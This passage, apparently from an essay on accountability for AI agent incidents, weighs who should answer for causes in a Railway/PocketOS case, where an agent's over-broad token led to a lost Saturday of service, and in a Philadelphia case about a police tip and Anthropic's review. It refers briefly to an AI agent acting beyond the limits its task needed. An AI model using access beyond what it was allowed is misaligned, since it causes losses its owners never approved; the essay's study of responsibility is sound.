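The same test points to Railway when applied to the two companies together. Railway only had to extend an existing 48-hour delay, which it did within about a week, and the change protected all its customers. But PocketOS cannot appoint an owner at Railway, and who pays for the lost Saturday depends on the contract and the law.

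If Railway had clearly offered a token that could only manage web addresses, and Crane had chosen the broader one for convenience, he would answer for the cause as the owner of the agent's limits.

People can argue about what counts as the least effort under this rule, and precautions look easier after an accident. A fixed order, in which the owner of the configuration always answers for the cause, would be quicker but would sometimes blame someone who could not have prevented the accident. The deadline is a compromise, although owners who expect the manager to favour them may wait for it.

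In the Philadelphia case, the rule would have separated telling the police from finding the cause. Anthropic says it shared its finding as soon as its technical review was complete. But the police could have found the tip in their records with little more than its date and wording, so an owner could have called them on 28 September. That would have saved nine or ten days, though it would not have shortened the 72 days before that, when nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip.
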